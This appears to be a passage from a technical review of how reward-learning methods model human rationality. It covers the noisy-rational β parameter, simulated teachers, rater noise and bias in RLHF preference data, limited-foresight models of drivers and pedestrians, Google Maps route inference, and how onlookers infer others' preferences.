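| 0.5 | 0 |

Perfect rationality is the case of no shortfall. Above 0.5, β is negative, and the person takes the worse option more often than not.

Jeon and colleagues connect this to Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The formula represents only the average result of satisficing, though. It gives every option some chance of being chosen, while someone who takes the first option above a threshold never takes one below it.

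The derivation also gives a reason not to expect the same β everywhere. Suppose there is one best option and nine others that are each 1 unit worse. A person with β = 1 picks the best only 23% of the time, compared with 73% when there is only one alternative, and their average shortfall rises from 0.27 to 0.77. To keep it at 0.27, they would need a β of about 3.2. So if a person always accepts the same average shortfall, their β depends on the set of options.

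### A default β or a fitted one

Researchers have often left β at 1 or used one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours, and each colour had its own reward. The people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of paths, or chose when a robot should stop.

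The researchers first estimated β from a calibration round, in which they told each simulated person what to want and collected five pieces of feedback for each of four reward functions. Then they inferred a new, unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They compared the fitted β with the default of 1 and with the true value, and measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on the inferred reward.

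When people chose very noisily, the fitted β led to much smaller losses than the default and did about as well as the true value. The default did little harm when people were more rational than it implied. It made the estimated reward values less accurate, but the robot's best route stayed much the same.

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. The most useful one concerns what happens when someone picks an option that is worse than the best by some amount d. The true reward then gives that choice a probability of at most

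exp(−β × d)

For a choice 0.5 worse than the best, the limit is 0.61 if the observer assumes β = 1 and 0.007 if they assume β = 10. After three such choices, the limits are 0.22 and 0.0000003. An observer who assumes near-perfect rationality will therefore accept almost any other explanation before concluding that the person made a mistake.

They also argue that a higher β makes the observer more confident. At β = 0 the observer learns nothing from a choice, and as β goes to infinity the observer rules out every reward under which the choice wasn't the best available. Ruling these rewards out is risky when the choice may have been a mistake. The proof compares these two extremes, and confidence need not rise with every increase in β between them.

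The remaining proposition is false in general. According to it, if the person is perfectly rational, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. In the earlier example, the person prefers A to B by 1, 2 or 3 units. If the true gap is 1, a perfectly rational person chooses A, but an observer who assumes β = 1 expects that choice more often the larger the gap is, so the true gap fits worst. The proof relies on the person's choice being the best one under the true reward, but a different reward can still explain that choice better.

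A weaker claim does hold and can explain most of the asymmetry. If the person picks the best of N options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/N, which is what it would be for someone with no preference. A perfectly rational person's choices are therefore never strong evidence against the true reward, however low the observer sets β. This fits Shah and colleagues' results, in which treating a noisy person as optimal did far more damage than treating an optimal person as noisy.

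### Biases that a lower β can and cannot absorb

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people some of the biases from Chan and colleagues' catalogue, plus noise, and fitted β as if there were only noise. For people who were short-sighted, or who cared mostly about the most intense moment, the fitted β usually beat the default. When people had both biases, the robot lost 37% of the attainable reward with the default, 11% with the fitted β and 5% with the true model of the person. (These averages are rough, with standard errors of around 10 points.)

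A short-sighted person often misses the best path, so assuming they choose more randomly than they do at least keeps the observer from treating every detour as evidence of what they want. For short-sighted people, lowering the default rationality setting from 1 to 0.5 removed much of its disadvantage, and raising it to 5 made the results worse.

Fitting β didn't help with optimists. Their best-fitting β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value from the calibration round was a poor guide to the next task. With very strong optimism or pessimism, no reward function in the noisy-rational model came close to reproducing the person's behaviour.

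The noisy-rational model could imitate extremely short-sighted people quite well, but it could do so with almost any reward, so the observer still couldn't tell what those people wanted.

The observer can sometimes avoid a bias by asking for a different kind of feedback. For example, someone who underestimates how often they will slip may demonstrate a bad route, but this optimism won't affect how they compare two finished routes, because any slips have already happened.

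### Seven people on a slippery grid

To test this with real behaviour, Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and anyone who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. People could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. The researchers estimated each person's β from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

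Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people nearly always chose correctly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

These p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the averages count 35 trials as separate although only seven people produced them. The larger weakness is that the participants didn't pursue their own preferences; they saw on the screen what each colour was worth. This made it possible to estimate β, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult elsewhere. Someone who steers carefully towards squares worth points in an experiment may be more or less careful when deciding what they want from a household robot.

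### Which question to ask

The assumed β also affects which type of feedback an observer should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that a robot learns fastest from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later, but in that test they treated every answer as perfectly rational. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if β was equally low for both.

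The example with nine worse options helps to explain this. At β = 1, a person picks the best of ten only 23% of the time but the better of two 73% of the time. At β = 5, the figures are 94% and 99%, so the larger menu reduces accuracy only slightly, and a choice from it rules out nine alternatives instead of one.

In one test, people were careful with comparisons (β = 10) and very erratic with demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both asked the wrong questions, and using the correct values only to interpret the answers didn't fix this. Underestimating β does little harm when a robot interprets an answer, but it can make the robot neglect the most reliable kind of feedback.

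Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a separate β for each aspect of a task. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer it well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot detects this from the demonstrations, offers two paths that differ in their distance from people, and asks the user to focus on that distance. When it interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for every aspect it didn't mention.

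In simulations, directing questions at the neglected aspects beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, both the choice of questions and the explanations made the inferred rewards more accurate. But the method relies on people following the instruction. If a user picks a path because it avoids the laptop, a robot that has set the β for that aspect to zero may conclude that the user cares about distance from people.

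### A perfect teacher and five flawed ones

These tests involved small grids or robots and only a few things to care about. In 2021, researchers training simulated robots to walk or use their arms needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which usually came from a program that always preferred the better of two clips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought this was unrealistic, so in *B-Pref* they added five simulated teachers with flaws or habits that real people might have.

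| Simulated teacher | How they compare two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Always prefers the clip with more total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

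The short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for each step that follows it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues used the six teachers to train a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker, and a robot arm that had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They tried two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which both fit a reward function to the teacher's answers while training a program to maximise that reward. They scored the walking tasks by the true reward the robot earned, relative to that earned by a robot trained directly on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

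PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfectly rational, skipping and equal teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues put the short-sighted teacher in neither group. Treating every answer as slightly uncertain, a common remedy for wrong labels, made little difference.

On the four-legged walker, the robot learned more from teachers who skipped some questions or called some clips equal than from the perfectly rational teacher. A likely reason is that perfectly rational choices don't show how strong a preference is, as in Chan and colleagues' study, while an answer of "equal" indicates that the gap is small.

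Both methods fit every teacher with the noisy-rational formula, so their model was wrong for the perfectly rational teacher too. This did little harm, consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' findings. The mistaken teacher is harder for the formula to represent, because this teacher is wrong 10% of the time even when one clip is far better. The formula predicts 90% correct answers only when the two clips' rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the teacher prefers A to B and B to C, no reward function can fit all three pairs, because gaps of 2.2 between A and B and between B and C add up to 4.4 between A and C, where the formula also needs 2.2.

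Researchers have kept using these teachers. *RIME* (2024), for example, uses the perfectly rational, equal and mistaken ones to test a method for learning from noisy preferences. The teachers make it easy to see which kind of error a method can tolerate, but each has at most one flaw, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of them closely resembles a real person.

### Comparing a language model's answers

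Developers of language models use the same approach on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model (a program that gives each answer a score) learns to predict which one they preferred. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) sets it out, this is the noisy-rational formula with two options, β = 1 and the answers' scores as utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the people's actual preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

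−ln P(preferred answer beats the other)

In language-model training, fixing β at 1 does no harm if everyone is equally reliable, because the scores have no fixed scale. β matters when some people or comparisons are more reliable than others. Ghosal and colleagues' default was harmful because they had fixed the scale of the rewards.

If raters made no errors and always preferred one answer to another, a larger gap between the two answers' scores would always fit the data better, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Developers avoid this by limiting the scores or stopping the training early, but then the gap depends on the limit or stopping point as well as on what people want.

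Even noise-free ratings can lead to bad results if raters have wrong beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies raters who judge a step by what they think the program will do next. Someone who overestimates a program's skill may approve a risky step that only a more capable program could follow up safely. The paper works out how much such a mistake can reduce performance when preferences contain no noise, and treats noisy ratings as a separate case.

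### How often are raters wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a well-known collection of human comparisons, are wrong (about 125,000 out of 322,000). For some other collections, the estimate is close to 50%, the error rate expected from random labeling.

We can't work out how often raters agree from the 39% error rate alone. If two raters each made independent errors on 39% of comparisons, whatever the question, they would agree about 52% of the time. If they instead guessed on the hardest 78% of comparisons and got the rest right, each would still be wrong 39% of the time, but they would agree on 61%. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything. The paper notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, which makes the first case unlikely.

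Calling a choice "wrong" also assumes that there is a right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. Suppose half the raters choose the detailed answer nine times in ten and the other half choose it one time in ten. Their combined choices split evenly, so a reward model gives the two answers the same score, just as it would if everybody flipped a coin. *PEBS* (2026) likewise objects that pooling choices describes an average rater who may not resemble anyone.

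*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group are not enough to identify the types of rater in it, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Knowing who gave each rating also helps. PEBS uses this information to adjust each rater's scale separately, and pulls the adjustments towards the group's average so that a few odd ratings don't count for too much.

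Shared errors are more dangerous than independent ones, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, but the raters are tired and B is easier to read, which is worth 0.5 to them at that moment. They will prefer B about 55% of the time, and collecting more ratings will only make the reward model more likely to score B above A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters in distress, whose shared working conditions could push their judgements in the same direction. The argument is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, so the size of the effect in real data is unknown.

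### Giving each rater their own β

If some raters are careful and others are not, it makes sense to estimate a separate β for each. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this without knowing the right answers in advance. Its method alternates between estimating the scores from the ratings, giving more weight to reliable raters, and estimating each rater's reliability from how well the scores predict their choices. β runs from −1, for someone who reverses their answers, through 0, for someone who guesses, to 1.

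They tested it on two sets of real comparisons with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 people had compared photographs of faces and picked the older person, about 250,000 times in all. In the other, 624 people had judged which of two passages was harder to read.

| Percentage of pairs in the right order | Same β for everyone | A β for each rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 79.01 | 79.21 |
| Reading difficulty | 68.04 | 69.59 |

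The gain on the age data is tiny, partly because the people who collected them had already removed raters who failed easy test questions. Independent errors also tend to cancel out when many people rate the same items. They bring the scores closer together but mostly leave them in the right order.

Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the age data until they made up 44% of all raters. Some guessed, some always picked the photograph on the same side, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. The method with a β for each rater held up well, while the accuracy of the model with a single β dropped substantially. Estimating each rater's reliability is therefore a good precaution when a developer doesn't know who is answering, but it adds little once someone has removed the worst raters.

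Neither data set involved language models, and the questions in both had correct answers. When people judge which answer is more helpful, a fitted β measures agreement with the other raters. If eight of ten raters prefer longer answers whatever they contain, and the other two check the facts, the best-fitting scores will follow length, the eight will get a high β, and the other two will look like spammers. Flipping the sign of every β and every score would fit the choices equally well, so the observer must assume that most raters are trying to give the right answer.

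A single β per rater is also a crude summary of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer models in which a rater's reliability varies with the type of question or with characteristics of the rater. A doctor might have a higher β for medical answers than for poems.

Simulated spammers may also be easier to detect than real ones. *REALM* (2026) tests a method for learning from unreliable labels on simulated people whose errors break the method's assumptions, including some who make the same mistake each time. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired real people to label texts, because programs that imitate annotators may miss how people behave. For example, some of the real annotators refused to answer. Both studies used category labels,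 which are easier to check than preferences.

### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Estimating a β for each rater doesn't help if nearly everyone makes the same mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tackles this by setting β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then uses

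β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on questions known to mislead people. In one, many people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A standard reward model would learn to score that answer higher too, but the language model trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often and did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

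With this method, a minority of unbiased choices can outweigh a biased majority. Suppose 75 of 100 comparisons are biased, and the judge assigns those an 80% chance of being biased and the others 20%. When training starts with equal scores, each comparison pulls on them in proportion to its β. The 75 biased choices have a combined pull of about 3.6, and the 25 unbiased ones about 23.8.

The method nearly ignores biased choices, so it depends on the judge to recognise them. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong. Identifying biased choices is feasible for errors like the one about Linda, because probability theory determines which answer is right. It would be much harder for a preference for long or flattering answers, where a judge that lowered β might be correcting a bias or discounting what people like.

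## Drivers, pedestrians and game players: full planning against limited planning

Researchers who work with recordings of real people usually can't check the rewards they infer, so they compare models by how well each one predicts what people do.

A model can predict well and still get the reward wrong. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow car. Overtaking would cost them 3 units in danger and stress, and would then let them go faster for ten seconds. A driver who values the extra speed at 1 unit per second but looks only two seconds ahead puts the value of overtaking at

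2 × 1 − 3 = −1

A driver who looks all ten seconds ahead but values the speed at only 0.2 units per second gets the same answer:

10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1

Under the noisy-rational formula, both drivers would also overtake by mistake equally often, so the two explanations predict this behaviour equally well. But over the full ten seconds, overtaking is worth 7 units to the short-sighted driver and −1 to the far-sighted one, so a driverless car should overtake only for the short-sighted driver.

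Watching the drivers in other situations can help tell them apart. If the faster stretch lasted only two seconds, the short-sighted driver would still value overtaking at −1, but the far-sighted driver would value it at −2.6 and would make fewer mistakes. This works only if each driver looks equally far ahead in every situation, and real people may not.

### Pedestrians and drivers whose foresight changes

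Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people add up rewards over the whole future and choose by the noisy-rational formula. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. For example, people planned less far ahead under time pressure, and they stopped thinking an option through once they came to a large loss. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model in which a person's foresight is limited and depends on the situation.

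They tested it on recordings of two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to guide a figure across busy roads. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points if a car hit them. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road among 35 other cars, and earned points more quickly the faster they drove. They crashed in 72% of attempts. Neither game's score shows how much each player cared about points or minded crashing.

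The researchers fitted a separate model to each person in three stages:

1. They set up four planners that share one reward but differ in foresight. The pedestrian planners add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. The driving planners use 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. For anything later, each planner relies on a learned estimate.
2. They had the planners play the game while another program learned to tell the planners' actions from the person's. This training adjusts the reward so that actions typical of the person earn more. The planners then practise to earn more of the new reward, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.
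3. They froze the reward and the planners, and trained a small network called a router. It takes in the current situation and gives each planner a weight, so that the weighted mixture makes the person's real actions as probable as possible.

The predicted probability of action a in situation s is then

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

where p(h | s) is the router's weight for the planner that looks h steps ahead. The standard method has a single planner with no limit on its foresight and a γ of 0.99. In both methods, the researchers added a fixed penalty for crashing, and for pedestrians a bonus for getting across, so neither method had to infer the whole reward.

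"Foresight" is a slightly misleading word for h. According to the paper's analysis, training would push all four planners towards the same behaviour if their estimates of later rewards were perfect. The number of steps therefore reflects something about how a program learned, and may not match how far a person looked ahead.

### How well the models predicted people

Kim and colleagues withheld 8 of the 40 shared pedestrian maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios while fitting the models. They then counted how often each model's most probable action was the one the person took.

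| Percentage of actions predicted | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Four planners, weights fixed for each attempt | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Four planners, weights change with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, no reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Changing how far ahead the model assumes people plan beat the standard method by about ten points for pedestrians and nine for drivers. A program that simply imitated people, without inferring what they wanted, did better still. But on the highway, people did nothing in 79.4% of the steps, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would match the imitation program and beat every model that infers a reward.

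Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, fell from 15.7 with the standard method to 1.58 for pedestrians, and from 4.4 to 1.51 for drivers. These are large improvements, but giving each of the five actions a 20% chance would score 1.61 (ln 5), only slightly worse, and even the better model is often confident about the wrong action.

The advantage of limited foresight is easier to see when the models play the game. The standard method, which assumes near-optimal planning, produced pedestrians who crossed safely 27 percentage points more often than the real participants, who succeeded about half the time. The model with changing foresight reduced this excess to 8 points and also came closer to matching how often people stood still.

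It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from foresight. A mixture of programs often predicts better than one program, however they differ. In one set of driving models, four equally weighted planners predicted 68.8% of actions, compared with 72.0% when the router set the weights. None of the paper's comparisons includes a mixture of reward-based planners that all look equally far ahead, which would separate the effect of foresight from the effect of mixing.

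The standard method also learns a potential-shaping term, which the new model leaves out. Without that term, the standard method's accuracy on the highway rose from 62.9% to 64.4%. Limiting a single planner's foresight then added only about one point. The case for limited foresight is stronger for the pedestrians, where removing the term made almost no difference and limiting a single planner's foresight added six points.

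### Did the better model find a different reward?

The two methods inferred similar rewards. For each person, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards inferred by the standard and new methods across all actions in the situations that person had faced. The average correlation was 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rerunning the same method from a different random start gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.85 for pedestrians and between 0.83 and 0.87 for drivers. Changing the assumption about foresight therefore changed the reward only a little more than rerunning the method did, and perhaps no more for drivers.

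So most of the gain in prediction seems to come from better modeling of how people act on their preferences, and little from inferring those preferences more accurately. The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either inferred reward is right, because the methods are mostly the same and could make the same errors. Kim and colleagues also don't treat the inferred reward as the truth about a person.

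The rewards do more than reproduce the behaviour. The researchers sorted the pedestrian situations into ten kinds by whether the person was on a road and how close the nearest car was. Both rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, but in six of them participants waited more often than they stepped forward. A natural reading is that people wanted to cross but waited because of what might happen next.

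### Anxiety, impulsivity and the limits of the measure

Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses. More anxious pedestrians seemed to vary their foresight less between situations, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.03). The correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.11) after they controlled for game scores.

Their checks cast further doubt on the link. They simulated participants whose mixture of planners never changed with the situation, fitted the router to this behaviour, and still found a correlation with anxiety of −0.24. The result may reflect which planners suit a person overall rather than how much the person adapts. The correlation also depended on how long they trained the router. When they stopped training at the point where the router best predicted withheld actions, the correlation was −0.08.

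The other link was with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. Near a car, inferred foresight fell on average for pedestrians and rose for drivers, and more impulsive people shifted further in the same direction as their group. With game scores controlled for, the correlation was 0.42 for drivers (p = 0.003) and −0.25 for pedestrians (p = 0.08). The driving result held after also controlling for how often people braked, accelerated or changed lanes.

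But the measure is unstable for drivers. When Kim and colleagues trained the models again, a driver's shift in one run had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the same driver's shift in another. They suggest a more direct test, putting people under time pressure to see whether their inferred foresight falls.

### Routes from 110 million trips

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred what travellers care about from 110 million real trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

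Google had a practical reason to infer a reward rather than imitate people's turns. An imitation program has to learn what to do at each junction for every possible destination. With a reward, Google can compute a value for each link in the network once, then use those values to find a route between any two places.

Barnes and colleagues assumed that a traveller's choices are noisy for the first H steps of a route, and that the traveller then follows the best path to the destination. A step is one road segment, and the average car trip had about 100. At H = 0, the traveller is perfectly rational. At H = 1, they may make a mistake at the next step but expect to make none afterwards, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With no limit on H, their choices are noisy for the whole route.

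The traveller takes the whole trip into account in every version, and H limits how far the noise extends. The study therefore doesn't test short-sightedness, though people sometimes describe it as comparing a ten-step planning horizon with an unlimited one.

The researchers compared these assumptions in nine test cities by counting how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. The methods in the bottom four rows all use the same type of reward model.

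| Percentage of routes matched | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Perfectly rational traveller | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Noise at the next step only | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Noise for a limited number of steps | 50.3 | 55.6 |
| Noise at every step | 50.1 | 54.9 |

Ten noisy steps worked best. The study's often-quoted 16% to 24% improvement in routes compares the full system with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The difference between limited noise and noise at every step is only 0.2 percentage points for cars, with a p-value of 0.05.

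Barnes and colleagues suggest that people consider many paths for the next stretch of road and simplify the rest. Such a small difference is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Noise at every step also made training unstable, which could account for the difference. The clearer benefit was that training with ten noisy steps was 70% faster.

Allowing for some noise mattered more. Models that assumed perfect rationality matched about three percentage points fewer routes than those that assumed noise, for both cars and two-wheelers. With a simpler reward model that had one adjustable number per link, the gap for cars shrank to less than one point. The choice of reward model could matter more than the assumption about rationality. When noise was assumed at every step, replacing the simplest reward model with the most flexible one increased the share of car routes matched by about five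 points.

They always recommended the single best route under the inferred reward, whatever they had assumed about travellers when inferring it. The system therefore still planned for people as a perfectly rational chooser would, even though such a chooser was not the best model of the people themselves.

### When a reward corrects the map

Some of the rewards in the Google study are not preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although nobody ever closed the gate. Drivers used the road, and the model accounted for this by giving it a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads.

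This improved the recommended routes, but no driver especially liked the gate. If someone corrected the map but left the reward in place, the system could start sending people out of their way to drive through the gate. False beliefs about breakdowns could cause a similar problem in Rust's bus study.

Other parts of the reward may have similar problems. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so some people may have taken a route because Google suggested it. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length, but they acknowledge that their system will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

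### Cooks who repeat their mistakes

When a game has a clear goal, researchers can treat the reward as known, instead of inferring it, and test whether a model of choice predicts what people do. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did this with Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens.

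They thought the noisy-rational model was weak in treating each mistake as independent of earlier ones, so that past mistakes don't help to predict the next. Suppose someone can walk to work by route A or by route B, which is shorter. If the product of β and the difference in reward is 2, the model gives route A a 12% chance each day. After the person has taken route A four days in a row, the prediction for the fifth day is still 12%.

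Laidlaw and Dragan proposed that people choose a whole way of behaving, called a policy, and stick to it. Better policies are more likely:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The observer starts with these probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule after each action. To simplify, suppose the walker has a habit of taking either route A or route B and keeps to it 95% of the time. The observer starts with a 12% probability that the habit is A. After four days of route A, that probability is almost 100%, and the observer predicts a 95% chance of route A on the fifth day.

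Overcooked allows far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network with 1,000 extra inputs, where each setting of those inputs produced a different player. The training rewarded high scores and variety. They then generated games by 50,000 of these simulated players and, still using no human data, trained another network to predict each action from the earlier ones.

On the human recordings, neither the noisy-rational model nor a program trained to play optimally with a copy of itself was more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy-based model predicted people nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other human players, and it adapted to each new pair within a game of about three minutes. Programs trained with players simulated by the policy-based model also worked better with a stand-in for a human partner than programs trained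 with noisy-rational players.

The noisy-rational model's failure is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10, rather than fitting it to people's actions, because lower values produced players who scored almost nothing. A β of 0 is equivalent to random guessing, so a fitted β would have predicted those actions at least as well as guessing.

As on the highway, people spent most of their time doing nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these pauses, the noisy-rational model predicted better, though still not as well as the policy-based model or imitation. Leaving them out also showed that the reward mattered, because a model of consistent players with no goal then did poorly. With the pauses included, it had predicted almost as well as the best models, mainly by predicting pauses.

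### If a model fails with the right reward

On inverse reinforcement learning, Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisy-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, "it will be impossible to infer the correct reward" from behaviour alone.

This is too strong as a general rule. To recover a reward, an observer needs the true reward to fit the person's choices better than the alternatives do, which can happen even with a poor model of choice. The noisy-rational model mispredicts the walker's route, but an observer using it could easily infer that the walker was going to the office and not to the gym. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed people choose optimally recovered most of the reward from people with consistent biases.

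The argument is much stronger when the possible rewards include a taste for the mistake itself. Suppose the walker may prefer route A by as much as they would otherwise prefer B. Under the noisy-rational model, each trip by route A multiplies the odds of this taste by about 7.4, so four trips multiply them by about 3,000. Under the habit model, all four trips follow from one choice of habit, so they multiply the odds by only about 7.4. An observer who treats the four trips as independent choices will become almost certain of a preference that the walker may not have.

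Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to infer rewards better for this kind of reason, but left testing this for later work. In their Overcooked experiments, where the observer already knew what the players wanted, the model was better at predicting what the players did.

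## What onlookers and language models infer from another person's choices

People often guess someone's preferences from their choices. If a friend orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, you may conclude they like aubergine. If it was also the only box with a biscuit, you may suspect they wanted the biscuit. Psychologists study such guesses to learn how rationally people assume others choose. Researchers also use these guesses as a standard for computer programs that infer preferences.

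### Ranking 47 choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, proposed that onlookers have a rough idea of how preferences lead to choices and use it to infer preferences from choices. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing up to five bags of sweets and which bag somebody had taken. The chosen bag always contained a particular sweet, X, and the students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of the students saw electric shocks instead of sweets and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

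The researchers' model adds up the utilities of the sweets in each bag and assumes that the person chooses by the noisy-rational formula with β = 1. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice)

P(choice) is the average probability of the choice over all the utilities the person might have.

Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. We can compare someone who gives up two sweets to get X with someone who takes a bag containing nearly everything.

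| Bag taken | Chance of this choice if X is worth 1 | Chance if X is worth 2 | Probability that X is worth 2, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, over a bag with A and B | 16.2% | 32.8% | 57.5% |
| X, A, B and C, over a bag with only D | 96.7% | 98.7% | 40.5% |

The first choice is about twice as likely if X is worth 2, so it is good evidence that the person likes X. The second person would almost certainly have taken the full bag whatever they thought of X, so their choice barely moves the probability from 40%.

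Jern and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the cards. The table shows how well each one matched the students' average order, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule for ranking the choices | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of X, given the choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X has the highest utility, given the choice | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| How unexpected the choice was | 0.74 | 0.59 |
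| How likely the choice would be if X were the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |

The bottom two rules each use only one part of Bayes' rule. When only one bag is on offer, someone whose favourite is X will certainly take it, so the last rule treats this as excellent evidence that X is the favourite, even though the person had no choice. The rule based on surprise gives too much weight to someone picking one of four bags that all contain X.

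Older psychological theories suggest that onlookers rely on cues, such as how many sweets the person gave up. Jern and colleagues listed ten cues, fitted a weight to each, and tested the weighted cues on cards they had left out of the fitting. The correlations averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for their own model on the same cards. A method less prone to overfitting raised the cue-based figures to 0.85 and 0.88, nearly matching the model for shocks. A single cue also predicted more than half of the students in the shock group better than the model did.

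The model has an advantage over the theory of cues when cues conflict, because the theory doesn't determine which cue should count more. Suppose Lee chooses a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets, and Rachel chooses a bag with only X over two other single sweets. Lee gave up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but he may have chosen the bag for A. The model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, and so did the people Jern and colleagues asked.

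### Do onlookers expect perfect choices?

A model in which people always take the best bag makes nearly the same predictions for the 47 cards, so the high correlations don't show whether onlookers treat others as perfectly rational. Jern and colleagues therefore showed 30 people eight pairs of choices for which the two models make different predictions.

A perfectly rational person who takes X over A once will do so every time, so an onlooker learns nothing new from seeing the choice repeated. If people choose noisily, each repetition is further evidence that the person prefers X. In all eight pairs, the average judgement agreed with the noisy model. People even thought that taking X over several identical bags of A was better evidence than taking it over one. The noisy-rational formula gives the same result for near-identical teas.

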